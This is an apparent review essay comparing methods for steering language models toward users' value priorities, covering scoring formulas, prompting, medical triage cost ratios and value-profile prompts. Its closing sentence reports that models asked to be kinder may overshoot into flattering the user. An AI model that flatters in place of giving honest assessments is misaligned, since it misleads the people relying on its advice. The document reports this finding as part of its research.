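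The standard deviations show how much accuracy varied between targets, not how uncertain the averages are. With 60 targets, a standard deviation of 5.5 points gives each average a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a 3-point gap is probably not due to which targets the team sampled. However, the team used the same 336 cases for every target, and a different set could have changed the gap.

The design also favours scoring because the answer key and the scoring method both pick the nearest answer by Euclidean distance. With perfect scores, the method would get every case right. The prompted model isn't given the user's rule for trading care against liberty, so an answer based on a reasonable rule can still count as an error. In practice, doing the arithmetic outside the model is an advantage if the user has a definite rule, but many users who write "prioritize autonomy" don't have one.

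Moving from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the scoring method's accuracy by 9.4 points on HelpSteer2 but by only 0.8 on the moral cases. The labels for the moral cases may explain the small gain. An answer can involve loyalty without any of three crowdworkers thinking of a rule about it. Its loyalty label is then 0.5, and a model that detects the loyalty issue gives a score further from that label. With labels this rough, even an excellent judge of moral considerations would fall well short of 100% accuracy.

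### Where prompting fell behind

Two kinds of target were especially hard for the prompted model. The first was the low target, which sets every foundation to 0, so the correct answer is the one that goes most against them. Even without a target, the models leaned toward answers with high labels, which Adams and colleagues attribute to the models' training. Instructions to pick a low-scoring answer often failed to overcome that preference. The scoring method was about as accurate on low targets as on high ones.

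That similarity arises because, with two answers and one foundation, a target of 1 selects the higher-scoring answer and a target of 0 selects the lower-scoring one. If the model ranks the two answers correctly, both choices are right. A model that tends to choose caring answers can therefore still be useful for finding uncaring ones, because that tendency doesn't affect the choice.

Prompting also became less accurate as targets named more values. On HelpSteer2, its accuracy fell to chance when the target included all five attributes, and it dropped considerably on moral targets with all six foundations. The scoring method lost accuracy too, but it stayed above chance. It scores each value separately and combines the scores with a formula, whereas the prompted model has to consider every value at once.

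The scoring prompt contained worked examples and the standard value prompt didn't, which might have made the comparison unfair. To check, Adams and colleagues gave the prompted model five solved cases as well. Across two models and two datasets, its accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points. Removing the examples from the scoring method lowered its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The examples therefore helped scoring a little but don't explain why prompting did worse.

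Scoring was much slower than prompting for a single profile. On one graphics card, the small Llama model took about 221 seconds per moral case to score all six foundations with repeated sampling, compared with 11 seconds for the prompted choice. Some of that time was spent forcing the output into a fixed format. But an operator can reuse stored scores for other profiles, so at these speeds scoring takes less total time after about 20 profiles.

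### The same formula with Kaleido's scores

Adams and colleagues also tried Kaleido as the scorer. They gave it the question and answer together and turned its valence output into a score from 0 to 1 by adding the probability of "supports" to half the probability of "either". They used the same distance formula as before.

Kaleido did about as well as prompting, which was only slightly better than chance on the moral cases. It also did worse than Llama's scores. The version tested has 3 billion parameters, the same as the small Llama model, and the formula was the same, so the difference must come from the scores themselves. Kaleido had learned to judge whether considerations support short descriptions of actions, and a forum question followed by a chatbot's reply is a different kind of text.

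Like the main scoring method, though, Kaleido did about equally well on high and low targets. Its accuracy also held steady as the number of values in the target rose. Doing the arithmetic outside the model seems to protect against the model's tendency to favor high-scoring answers, but it can't make up for uninformative scores.

### Target levels and weights

A target level specifies how much of a value the chosen answer should express, whereas a weight specifies how much that value should count in the choice. Suppose two answers differ only on authority, with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. A target of 0.5 selects the first because its score matches exactly. Any positive weight on authority selects the second because a higher score adds more to the weighted sum.

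The break-up example shows the same thing with two values. The target of 0.5 for care and 1 for liberty selected the bridge-burning answer. Using the same two numbers as weights selects the amicable answer, which scores 0.5 × 0.83 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.915, over the bridge-burning answer, which scores 0.83.

Expanding the squared distance shows how the two rules are related. For each value, (score − target)² equals score² − 2 × score × target + target². The last term is the same for every answer, so it can't affect which one is nearest. The nearest answer is therefore the one with the largest value of

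(sum of target × score) − ½ (sum of score²)

The first part is a weighted sum that uses the targets as weights, and the second is a penalty on high scores. If all the answers had the same sum of squared scores, the penalty would be the same for each, and matching a target would give the same choice as weighting. Otherwise the penalty can change which answer is chosen, as it did in the break-up example.

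A target can select some answers that weights cannot. Suppose three answers score (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) for care and authority. If one value has more weight, the answer that scores highest on it wins, and if the weights are equal, all three tie. A target of (0.5, 0.5) picks the balanced answer. That could suit someone who wants moderate advice, though it is not what people usually mean by caring equally about two things.

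A weight of 0 on care means that care doesn't count either way, whereas a target of 0 asks for an answer that violates it. Prompting's failure on low targets may therefore matter less than it appears, since a user who wants care to count for less rarely wants the cruellest answer available. The middle of the target scale is ambiguous too, because an answer gets a label of 0.5 on authority if nobody mentioned authority or if one worker's +1 cancelled another's −1. A user who is indifferent to authority would do better to leave it out of the target than to set it to 0.5.

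The study supports taking the final choice away from the model when a user has an exact profile. It doesn't show whether raising a weight moves moral verdicts by the right amount. Adams and colleagues suggest weighted objectives as future work.

### Medical triage

Three other studies use cases about medical triage (deciding which patients to treat first). For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios to test six attributes. Some attributes are moral principles, such as fairness and moral desert (giving priority to patients who have behaved well), while others are closer to decision styles, such as risk aversion and sticking to protocol. Each scenario tests one attribute, with options that clearly express a high or low level of it.

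Value prompts worked fairly well here. Llama 2 13B made the requested choice about half the time without a target. A prompt describing the target raised this to 79.6% for high targets and 76.1% for low ones. Falcon 7B, a weaker model, didn't improve. The cases were much easier than those from the Moral Integrity Corpus, because each request named one value and the options were written to differ on it. There were also few cases, including only three on protocol.

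Hu and colleagues then sampled five answers under the prompt for the target and five under the opposite prompt, and subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose the model prefers the fair option by default. When told to be unfair, it picks the unfair option twice and the fair one three times, so a majority vote fails. When told to be fair, it picks the fair option all five times. After subtraction, the unfair option has 2 votes and the fair one has 3 − 5 = −2, so the unfair option wins. In the Llama 2 model, this raised accuracy to 83.0% on high targets and 86.4% on low ones. The procedure weights votes rather than values, but it cancels some of the model's default preference, much as scoring does.

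*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing such methods and tests prompting against Kaleido on these 62 scenarios. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the model treated the thief first. When prompted to favour moral desert, it treated the other person, citing "moral merit".

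Averaged over the six attributes, four prompted models made the requested choice 65.7% to 75.3% of the time, and two sizes of Kaleido did so 80.7% and 82.6% of the time. On fairness, however, both Kaleido models scored 50%, and every prompted model scored higher. The tests had only one high and one low target per scenario, so Kaleido's overall lead amounts to about a dozen choices out of 124.

Kaleido therefore beat prompting on triage but only matched it on the forum questions. This is probably because its scores are good enough to separate options that experts wrote to be different, but not chatbot answers that differ in several small ways. The number of values in the target doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Kaleido was close to chance on the forum questions even when the target named a single foundation.

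*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the triage set to 200 cases and tested a procedure closer to a weighted sum. The model lists the relevant attributes, scores each option on them, assigns weights, drops minor considerations and adds up the rest. It reads which value to favour and then chooses the weights itself, so the study tests structured scoring but not weights set by a user.

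GPT-4o made the requested choice 79.25% of the time with this procedure, compared with 69.25% for the best prompting method, which took a majority vote over three rounds of step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 68.0% on low targets, but only from 89.0% to 90.5% on high targets. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters barely improved overall (64.4% compared with 64.0%), because the procedure raised its accuracy by 15 points on low targets but lowered it by 14 on high ones.

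GPT-4o's remaining gap of 22.5 points between high and low targets is much larger than a blind scorer should produce. Chen and colleagues show the model the target while it assigns scores and weights, so its default preferences can affect both. This is a good reason to collect scores before showing the model the target.

Other checks also suggest that the scores matter most. Three annotators reviewed 80 worked cases, 40 of them medical, and found more errors in the scoring and filtering step than in any other. When a small Qwen model did every step of the triage task, accuracy was 68.4%. When the small model only extracted the facts and GPT-4o did the rest, accuracy rose to 76.5%, most of the way to GPT-4o's own result. In one listed error, the model calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 for two options and then recommended the one with the lower total. Using a program outside the model to compare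 the totals would prevent this mistake.

### Partial tests from 2026

Adams and colleagues used models that are now far behind the best available. No later study seems to have repeated their comparison on moral cases with models from 2026, though some newer work tests parts of it.

Prompting handles low targets worse on some models than on others. Kim and colleagues prompted ten models to favour or reject 32 values to different degrees. Phi-4 and Claude 4 shifted little, especially when told to reject a value. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 shifted a lot in both directions, even on values such as benevolence. An operator who needs low targets might therefore gain as much from changing the model as from changing the method.

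Pan and colleagues also compared prompts with their corrected activation steering, which applies numeric weights inside the model. This steering changes what the model emphasizes in its answers about climate, not its moral verdicts. An instruction to emphasize one value scored 16.9 points on their measure and steering scored 14.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between prompting and numeric steering. On 50 of the questions, a prompt that only named the value scored 12.6 points, one that also described it scored 21.5, and a persona prompt such as "You are an environmental justice advocate" scored 29.2. Numeric steering scored 15.3 on the same questions. A study that tries only one phrasing could therefore make prompting look better or worse than steering.

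When a request named several values, prompts matched the requested pattern better than steering did. On a scale from −1 (the opposite pattern) to +1 (a perfect match), prompts averaged 0.58 and corrected steering averaged 0.28. Differences between the tasks may explain why prompting did poorly on long targets in the 2025 study. Pan and colleagues gave equal weight to every value they named, which is easy to express in a sentence, and didn't test an uneven split such as 70% to 30%, where numbers should have the clearest advantage. Their model, which had only 3 billion parameters, also wrote its own answer, so it could work each value in instead of choosing between two finished answers.

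Even without a target, adding up a model's scores doesn't always produce the choice it would otherwise make. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models score drugs, policies and software. The sums of these scores matched the choices predicted from the models' past behaviour 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the models' direct choices.

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models judge how well a travel itinerary served a group of travellers with conflicting wishes. They rewrote each itinerary in 55 ways that changed the presentation but not the content, so a consistent judge should have given every version the same score. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, they compared weights that the model chose for each traveller with fixed equal weights, applied to the same satisfaction scores. For groups of eight, the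 variance of the overall score was 0.96 when the model set the weights and 0.72 when they were fixed.

A model asked to set its own weights may therefore weight the same people differently when the paragraphs are in a different order, and the same could happen with moral considerations. Fixing the weights removes that problem, but the scores may still be unstable. In this experiment, the satisfaction scores varied more than the weights did, and shifts in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance.

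## Experiments with numeric priorities written into the prompt

A numeric prompt is simpler to use than reweighting with an outside formula, but it works as well only if the verdicts change by as much as the numbers imply. The most careful tests come from medicine, where the numbers represent how bad each of two kinds of mistake is. One study of everyday moral dilemmas put numeric value profiles into prompts, but it measured something different.

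### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose a patient describes some symptoms and asks a model whether to go to the emergency department. Missing a real emergency is a false negative, and sending someone who doesn't need to go is a false positive. If p is the probability of an emergency, staying home has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Going has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Going is therefore the better choice when

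p > false-positive cost / (false-positive cost + false-negative cost)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit (a ratio of 10:1), a patient should go in when the chance of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the ratio is 1:10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A patient with a 30% chance of an emergency should go in under the first ratio and stay home under the second.

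This is a weighted sum with two terms, and the two costs are the weights. The danger of a missed emergency is a reason to go, scored p, and the waste of an unnecessary visit is a reason not to go, scored 1 − p. A model given a cost ratio therefore has a small version of the task it would have if given weights for autonomy and safety.

### Working backwards from choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used this relationship to find out which costs a model acts on. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, fever or infant colic. In one query, the model reported the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate query, it said whether the patient had the condition and whether it could decide, which allowed it to defer. Deferring had its own cost, so each set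 of costs contained two ratios, the cost of a false negative and the cost of a deferral, each relative to the cost of a false positive.

Only the two queries together reveal the costs behind the choices. If a model that never defers diagnoses heart disease whenever its stated probability is above 20%, it acts as if a false negative were four times as costly as a false positive. Real choices don't follow such an exact threshold, so the team fitted a discrete-choice model, a statistical tool from economics that assumes people usually, but not always, pick the option that is better for them. Here, the chance of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost), and the fitted costs are the ones that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful. Each ratio is a recovered weight that shows how much one mistake counted relative to another in the language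 model's actual choices, whatever the prompt requested.

The method assumes that the model's stated probabilities are close to the ones it acts on. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the median ratios recovered without steering by at most 2.5%. A consistent bias would matter more. If a model gives a 40% risk for patients it treats as having a 20% risk, the method recovers a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4.

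### Mixed results in diagnosis

The team then put specific costs in the prompt, recovered the ratios again, and measured in doublings how far they had moved. If the ratio was 2 without steering and the prompt specified 8, a recovered ratio of 4 is half the requested movement, and a recovered ratio of 1 is a move in the wrong direction. Anything from 80% to 120% of the requested movement counted as on target.

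The ratios usually moved in the intended direction, but the size of the change varied widely. GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target more often than the other models, but its ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and were the most likely to move too little. DeepSeek-R1's ratios were the most likely to move the wrong way, and Llama 4 Scout's were the most likely to overshoot. Wrong-way movement was more common for false negatives than for deferrals.

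Most of the shortfall seems to come from models acting on the wrong costs rather than choosing erratically. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each prompt would have reduced the total cost of mistakes if the model had adopted the requested costs exactly. The correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they used the recovered costs instead. The higher correlation is somewhat inflated because the team had fitted the recovered costs to the same decisions.

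Recovering a model's weights from its decisions works better than asking the model for them. The team asked each model for the relative costs of the mistakes, both in general and for particular patients. Combined with the model's own probabilities, these self-reported costs matched 24% to 60% of its unsteered decisions, while the recovered costs matched 61% to 82%. The recovered costs again had an advantage because they were fitted to those decisions. The self-report prompt also asked what the costs "should be" rather than which costs the model uses. But some gaps are too large for either explanation. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the self-reported costs matched none of its decisions about diabetes, while the recovered costs matched 98.6%.

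The study also found that adding a probability estimate to the prompt, without any costs, changed the recovered ratios, and models acted as if deferring had become more costly. This happened even when the estimate was the model's own answer from the other query. The decisions also became more consistent, with a single set of costs now explaining 85% to 100% of them. An operator who pastes stored relevance and valence scores into a prompt might likewise get more consistent verdicts, but with different effective weights.

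### Emergency triage

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, ran a simpler test on newer models. The models could only say yes or no to emergency care, so each request contained a single ratio. The team created 1,248 case variants by changing details in clinician-written cases, such as the patient's race, sex and barriers to care. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations, and requested seven ratios of missed emergencies to unnecessary referrals, from 1:100 to 100:1.

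| Configuration | Recovered ratio compared with the requested one |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Close |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 models, with reasoning | Close across most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at all levels | Right direction, but too little movement |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 models, without reasoning | Barely moved |

The Claude models fell short mainly at the extremes. A user could compensate by asking for a larger ratio than they wanted, but they would first have to measure how the particular model responds. Even then, a larger ratio might not help if the response has already levelled off.

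These results are clearly better than those from the diagnosis study. The models were newer and couldn't defer, and the prompt explicitly told them to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, while the earlier prompt listed the costs and asked the model to consider them. No experiment separates these three differences, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from stating the rule.

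The team also tried stating the threshold directly, for example by telling the model to recommend emergency care if the probability was at least 0.09. The results were similar. Configurations without reasoning still generally acted on a narrow range of low thresholds, even when the prompt specified a high one. Their main problem was therefore comparing a probability with a number in the prompt, not the harder step of converting costs into a threshold.

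When the prompt specified no costs, the recovered ratios varied considerably between models and between reasoning levels, so the same request can be a small adjustment for one model and a large one for another. On a subset of 576 clearer cases, asking GPT-5-mini with reasoning for a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the share of emergencies it caught by about half, without more unnecessary referrals. However, the subset had only 64 emergencies, which were 16 variants each of four medical situations.

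### Small models and quick answers

Reasoning also made a large difference in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The cases came from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. Each response contained both a probability and a decision, so the team could check one against the other.

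When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Larger models were barely better. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error rate to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger models, but the others still erred on 15% to 50% of items. Training on worked examples reduced errors further, to under 2% for the three stronger models on familiar kinds of wording. On kinds of wording missing from the training data, some trained models did worse than they had with step-by-step prompting alone.

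Adding costs to the prompt also shifted the probabilities that models gave in direct answers by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain, even though the evidence about each case stayed the same. In the diagnosis study, GPT-5's probabilities changed only slightly more when the prompt included costs than when the team simply repeated the question, while those of Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 changed considerably more.

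This matters for moral steering because a user who gives safety more weight doesn't want the model to conclude that the father in the care-home case is more likely to fall. Reweighting avoids this because the model produces its scores before it receives any weights.

Small models also often failed to detect that a number was missing. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of the prompts. Without training, models that answered directly were right about which costs, if any, were missing on only 11% to 43% of items. The instruction "Prioritize autonomy" also leaves out a number that the verdict may depend on, and a model may well answer without pointing this out.

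The wording of a numeric priority can matter as much as the number. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on classifying 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes, using 11 cost ratios and three wordings. Raising the cost of a missed case should push answers toward "high", and raising the cost of a false alarm should push them toward "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both. Those were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the same ratios were reworded.

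In most of the failures, the answers moved in roughly the same direction whichever cost the team raised. These models seem to have reacted to the presence of a large number without using what it referred to. Liu and colleagues could tell from the models' internal activity which mistake the prompt treated as worse, but the answers didn't reliably depend on that information. The models answered without reasoning first, so current reasoning models may do much better.

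### A threshold outside the model

The triage study also describes the medical equivalent of reweighting, which doesn't rely on the model to apply the ratio. The model outputs only a probability, and a program compares it with a threshold.

Using 1/11 as the threshold for a 10:1 ratio works well only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the patients given a probability of 9% have an emergency. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from cases that clinicians have already reviewed. For each possible threshold, the operator multiplies the number of missed emergencies by ten and adds the number of unnecessary referrals, then chooses the threshold with the lowest total.

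Choosing the threshold from reviewed cases can work even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If a model gives patients with a true risk of 9% a probability of 30%, a threshold of 9% would send far too many people to hospital. The reviewed cases would lead the operator to a threshold of about 30%, which selects the same patients as a calibrated model would at 9%. The exaggeration does no harm as long as patients at higher risk receive higher numbers.

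The models ranked cases well. With high reasoning, they gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time on the clearer cases, and 88% to 94% of the time when the team added the borderline cases and counted them as emergencies. However, the team chose the thresholds using the same cases it reported results on, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new patients. An operator would also have to choose a new threshold after switching to a model that exaggerates by a different amount.

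The same idea could help with a moral verdict. A user could judge a few dozen cases, and the operator could then move the cut-off for the weighted sum from zero to the value that best matches those judgments. But moving the cut-off doesn't always correct for distorted scores when the sum includes several considerations. Suppose two reasons for an act have true strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 in one case, and 0.9 and 0.1 in another. The true totals are 1.1 and 1.0, so the first case is stronger. If the model's scores for the first reason are the squares of the true strengths, the totals become 0.85 and 0.91. The scores for that reason are still in the right order, but the totals aren't, and no single cut-off can fix that. The operator would have to correct each score separately, which takes many more reviewed cases.

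### Value profiles with numbers

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, put numeric priorities into prompts about moral cases. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, each with a written reason. To reduce the chance that models would repeat memorized verdicts, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognized as coming from the forum.

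The measure is the gap between the share of people who find an act acceptable and the share of a model's answers that call it acceptable, so it tests how closely the model matches real people's judgments, not how well it follows the stated weights.

For their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, the team used Kaleido to extract values from the reasons people gave, then grouped these into 60 values, including autonomy, loyalty and punctuality. They estimated how often people mention each value when discussing each topic. For every human judgment of a dilemma, they drew a random value profile from the frequencies for the dilemma's topic and asked a model to judge the dilemma using that profile. They told the model that each value has an importance score from 0 to 1 and that the profile should entirely guide its judgment. A dilemma with 30 human judgments therefore gets 30 model answers.

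| Method | Average gap to human judgments, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personas with an age and gender | 29 |
| Personas with scores for age, gender and political leaning | 27 |
| Council of ten models, without profiles | 22 |
| Sampled value profiles | 8 |

The personas matched the demographics of the forum's users. For the first type, the team sampled from the ages and genders that some users had mentioned. For the second, they inferred scores from the other forums where each user had posted. Neither type helped. With no persona, three OpenAI models had gaps of 23 to 25 points.

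The council did only slightly better than a method that ignored the dilemma and answered "acceptable" half the time, and the personas did worse. Such a method would have a gap of about 5 points on dilemmas with the lowest level of agreement (50–60%) and about 45 points on those with the highest (90–100%). Its average gap would be about 25 points, because the dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each of five levels of agreement.

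The comparison also weakens one of the paper's most striking results. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the profiles reduced the gap from 31 points to 5, but an even split would do about as well. The profiles may have narrowed the gap just by making the answers more varied. The overall gap of 8 points is stronger evidence, because a method can reach it only by also matching people's answers in the clear cases.

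The profiles behind the main result came from reasons that people gave about the same dilemmas, so the result isn't a test on new data. This overlap probably didn't help much, since each profile reflects a whole topic and contains no verdicts. Russo and colleagues also tested 300 further dilemmas, on which the gap fell from 24 points to 11. They say that these dilemmas weren't used to build the list of values, but not whether they were used to calculate the topic frequencies. The 8-point result also uses the best of five settings for how much topics could differ. The other four gave gaps of 11.6 to 18.2 points, still smaller than the council's.

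It is harder to tell whether the numbers themselves had any effect, because the team never tested the same value names without numbers or with the numbers shuffled. Their example of what receives a score is a profile's three most salient values. If all the profiles were like this, the numbers were mostly a way to pick three names from a list of 60, and a prompt such as "care about loyalty, privacy and family" might have worked just as well.

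One comparison does suggest that the names of the values matter. Similar profiles built from the six moral foundations, with the same sampling procedure, gave no improvement over the existing baselines. Numeric importance scores are therefore not enough by themselves. The more specific values probably helped the model more because "punctuality" or "parental responsibility" can settle a family dispute that "authority" often can't.

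The study also didn't check whether individual answers followed their profiles. As Russo and colleagues point out, a model could keep its original verdict and justify it with the values in the prompt. The justifications did become more varied. The models' ten most common values fell from 82% of all mentions to 51%, compared with 35% for people's top ten. The team would have had to recover weights from the verdicts, as in the medical studies, to find out whether the verdicts followed the numbers.

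### From two error costs to many moral values

The failures in the medical studies probably carry over to moral cases. A model that can't weigh two mistakes by a given ratio is unlikely to apply a dozen weights correctly. Small models and models that answer without reasoning are therefore poor candidates for numeric prompts.

The successes are less certain to carry over. In triage, the model has to estimate one quantity, which has a right answer, and combine it with the costs using a standard rule from decision theory that the prompt named. The instruction "Give autonomy 70% of the weight and safety 30%" comes with no such rule. A model might multiply the weights by scores, treat them as a ranking, or look for a compromise that favors autonomy on most points. These readings are all reasonable, and they can lead to different verdicts.

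The triage study also can't detect side effects on other values, because it involves only the ratio between two costs. That ratio could only move too far, not far enough, or the wrong way, so every error in the study is miscalibration. With many values, a request for more weight on autonomy could also change the effective weight on loyalty or honesty.

A capable reasoning model could avoid some of these problems by writing out the full weighted sum. The arithmetic would be easy for current models, and the numeric prompt would then amount to reweighting inside the model's answer. The model would still see the weights while scoring, which could affect the scores. A researcher could test for this by having the model score the same moral cases with and without weights in the prompt, then recovering the weights from its verdicts. This would need far more cases than the triage study, because each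 dilemma involves only a few values and every weight needs enough cases in which it could change the verdict.

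## Experiments with prompts that name values

Few users will write out a weight for every value, because it is much easier to type "prioritize autonomy" and let the model work out what that means in each case. Prompts like this change what models write, usually in the intended direction. But most experiments measure which values a reply expresses, and a reply can express a value strongly without reaching a different verdict.

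### Naming one value

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested about the simplest value prompt possible. A model continued 1,000 short everyday dialogues, first with an instruction to write a short response, then with an instruction to write one that aligns with a named value, repeated for each of Schwartz's ten values. A separate classifier checked whether the value was present at the end of the dialogue.

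The score runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when more dialogues gain or keep the value, and lower when more lose it or never show it. Averaged over the ten values, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. According to the reported counts, the classifier found the value in about 55% of continuations before and 82% after. Self-direction improved most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

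This is good evidence that a single line of text can move a model in the right direction, but the test was easy. The model was old, with 13 billion parameters, and Abbo and Belpaeme chose a version without moral guardrails so that these wouldn't interfere. The classifier was only moderately accurate, and it may have counted a reply as a success when it simply repeated the value's name. They also didn't check what happened to the other nine values when they asked for one, so they couldn't have detected side effects.

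### Choosing which values to name

Most of a person's value profile is irrelevant to any given question. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested whether a prompt works better if it names only the values that matter for the question.

The profiles came from a representative survey of 959 Americans, who filled in the 57-item questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh subtracted each person's average from their scores, so a positive score means the person cares about that value more than most others. They then picked 152 profiles that were as different from each other as possible, eight with each value ranked highest.

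They also had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In one, the organiser of a small town's summer festival must decide whether to host a water-sports show that would liven up the event but could damage a recovering seagrass bed. The final test paired every profile with 132 of these requests.

For each scenario, a language model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The selection rule multiplies each rating by the person's importance score for that value and picks the two values with the highest products. The invented example below applies the rule to a daughter who asks whether to move her father into a care home.

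| Value | Importance to her | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-direction | +1.2 | 1 | +1.20 |
| Personal security | +0.6 | 1 | +0.60 |
| Dependability | +0.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Tradition | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |

The rule selects self-direction and personal security. The prompt then describes this person as strongly valuing both, defines the two values, and instructs the model to put them above tradition, which is relevant but unimportant to her.

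The method is a hybrid because it uses numeric scores to select values, then steers the model with a prompt that names those values but omits the scores. Raising the daughter's score for self-direction from 1.2 to 2.4 would therefore leave the prompt unchanged, but a small drop in her score for personal security, from 0.6 to 0.4, would replace that value with dependability.

The rule also has no valence score, so the model has to decide which option each value supports. In this example, self-direction and personal security may well favour opposite answers. The prompt omits the fact that she cares twice as much about self-direction, so the model has to settle the conflict itself. The random value profiles that Russo and colleagues put into prompts did include importance scores.

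### How closely the replies matched the profiles

A second language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then used rank correlation to compare two rankings of the values relevant to the scenario, one by importance to the person and one by strength in the reply. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

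| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile in words | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Two selected values | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |

Selected values did best on all three models, none of which is close to the best models of late 2026. For Llama, adding activation steering to the selected values raised the correlation to 0.478, and adding fine-tuning for each value instead raised it to 0.522.

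Telling the model the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference. This is weak evidence against persona prompts, because the prompt gave these details as background and didn't tell the model to answer as such a person. The test also compared replies with one individual's values, which can differ a lot from those of a typical member of the same group.

The full profile sorted all 19 values into five levels, from "strongly prioritize" to "much lower priority". It contained more information than the two selected values but worked less well. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to selection and to the contrast with lower-priority values, and one of their checks suggests that the contrast accounted for much of the difference. When they removed the clause about which values to put lower, the correlation for Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller sample,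 which is about the same as with the full profile.

Self-enhancement values, such as power, wealth and achievement, were the hardest to steer models toward. With two selected values in the prompt, Llama's correlation was 0.47 for people whose top value was tradition, but only 0.23 for people whose top value was dominance over others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models give caring and cautious advice by default, so a prompt has to change their advice more when the user has different priorities.

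### What human readers noticed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also had 51 people rate replies on the same six-point scale without knowing which prompt had produced them. The average rating for the two selected values rose by only 0.19 before rounding, from 4.44 without steering to 4.62 with it. Ratings of other relevant values rose by 0.01, and those of irrelevant values didn't change.

The small rise is compatible with the large gain in rank correlation, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. If a reply expresses security at 4.5 and self-direction at 4.4, raising self-direction by 0.2 reverses their order. The selected values also started high, since the rule tends to select values that are central to the scenario, which almost any sensible reply would discuss.

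The lack of change elsewhere suggests few side effects. But an average over many replies would hide a rise in one value if a fall in another cancelled it out. The readers also rated only the plain prompt with selected values, which is the weakest of the steering methods that use those values.

### Honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured a trade-off between values by inferring weights from a model's choices. Ratings of a reply don't show such trade-offs. For example, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is given the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses among eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

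The team fitted these choices with a cognitive model, a set of equations that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. In this model, a phrase's appeal is a weighted sum of how well it conveys the true rating, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as having a certain mix of honesty and kindness. Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" serves the third aim, because the speaker seems considerate while still hinting at the truth.

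Prompts shifted the recovered weights in predictable ways across models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A prompt to be accurate and informative "rather than make someone feel good" raised the weight on conveying the truth, and the opposite prompt lowered it. A prompt to do both produced a result between the two. This is some of the best evidence for value prompts, because it comes from the models' choices and the same pattern appeared in three model families.

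The models shifted much more than people given the same goals did, so a user who wants a slightly kinder adviser may get one that flatters.

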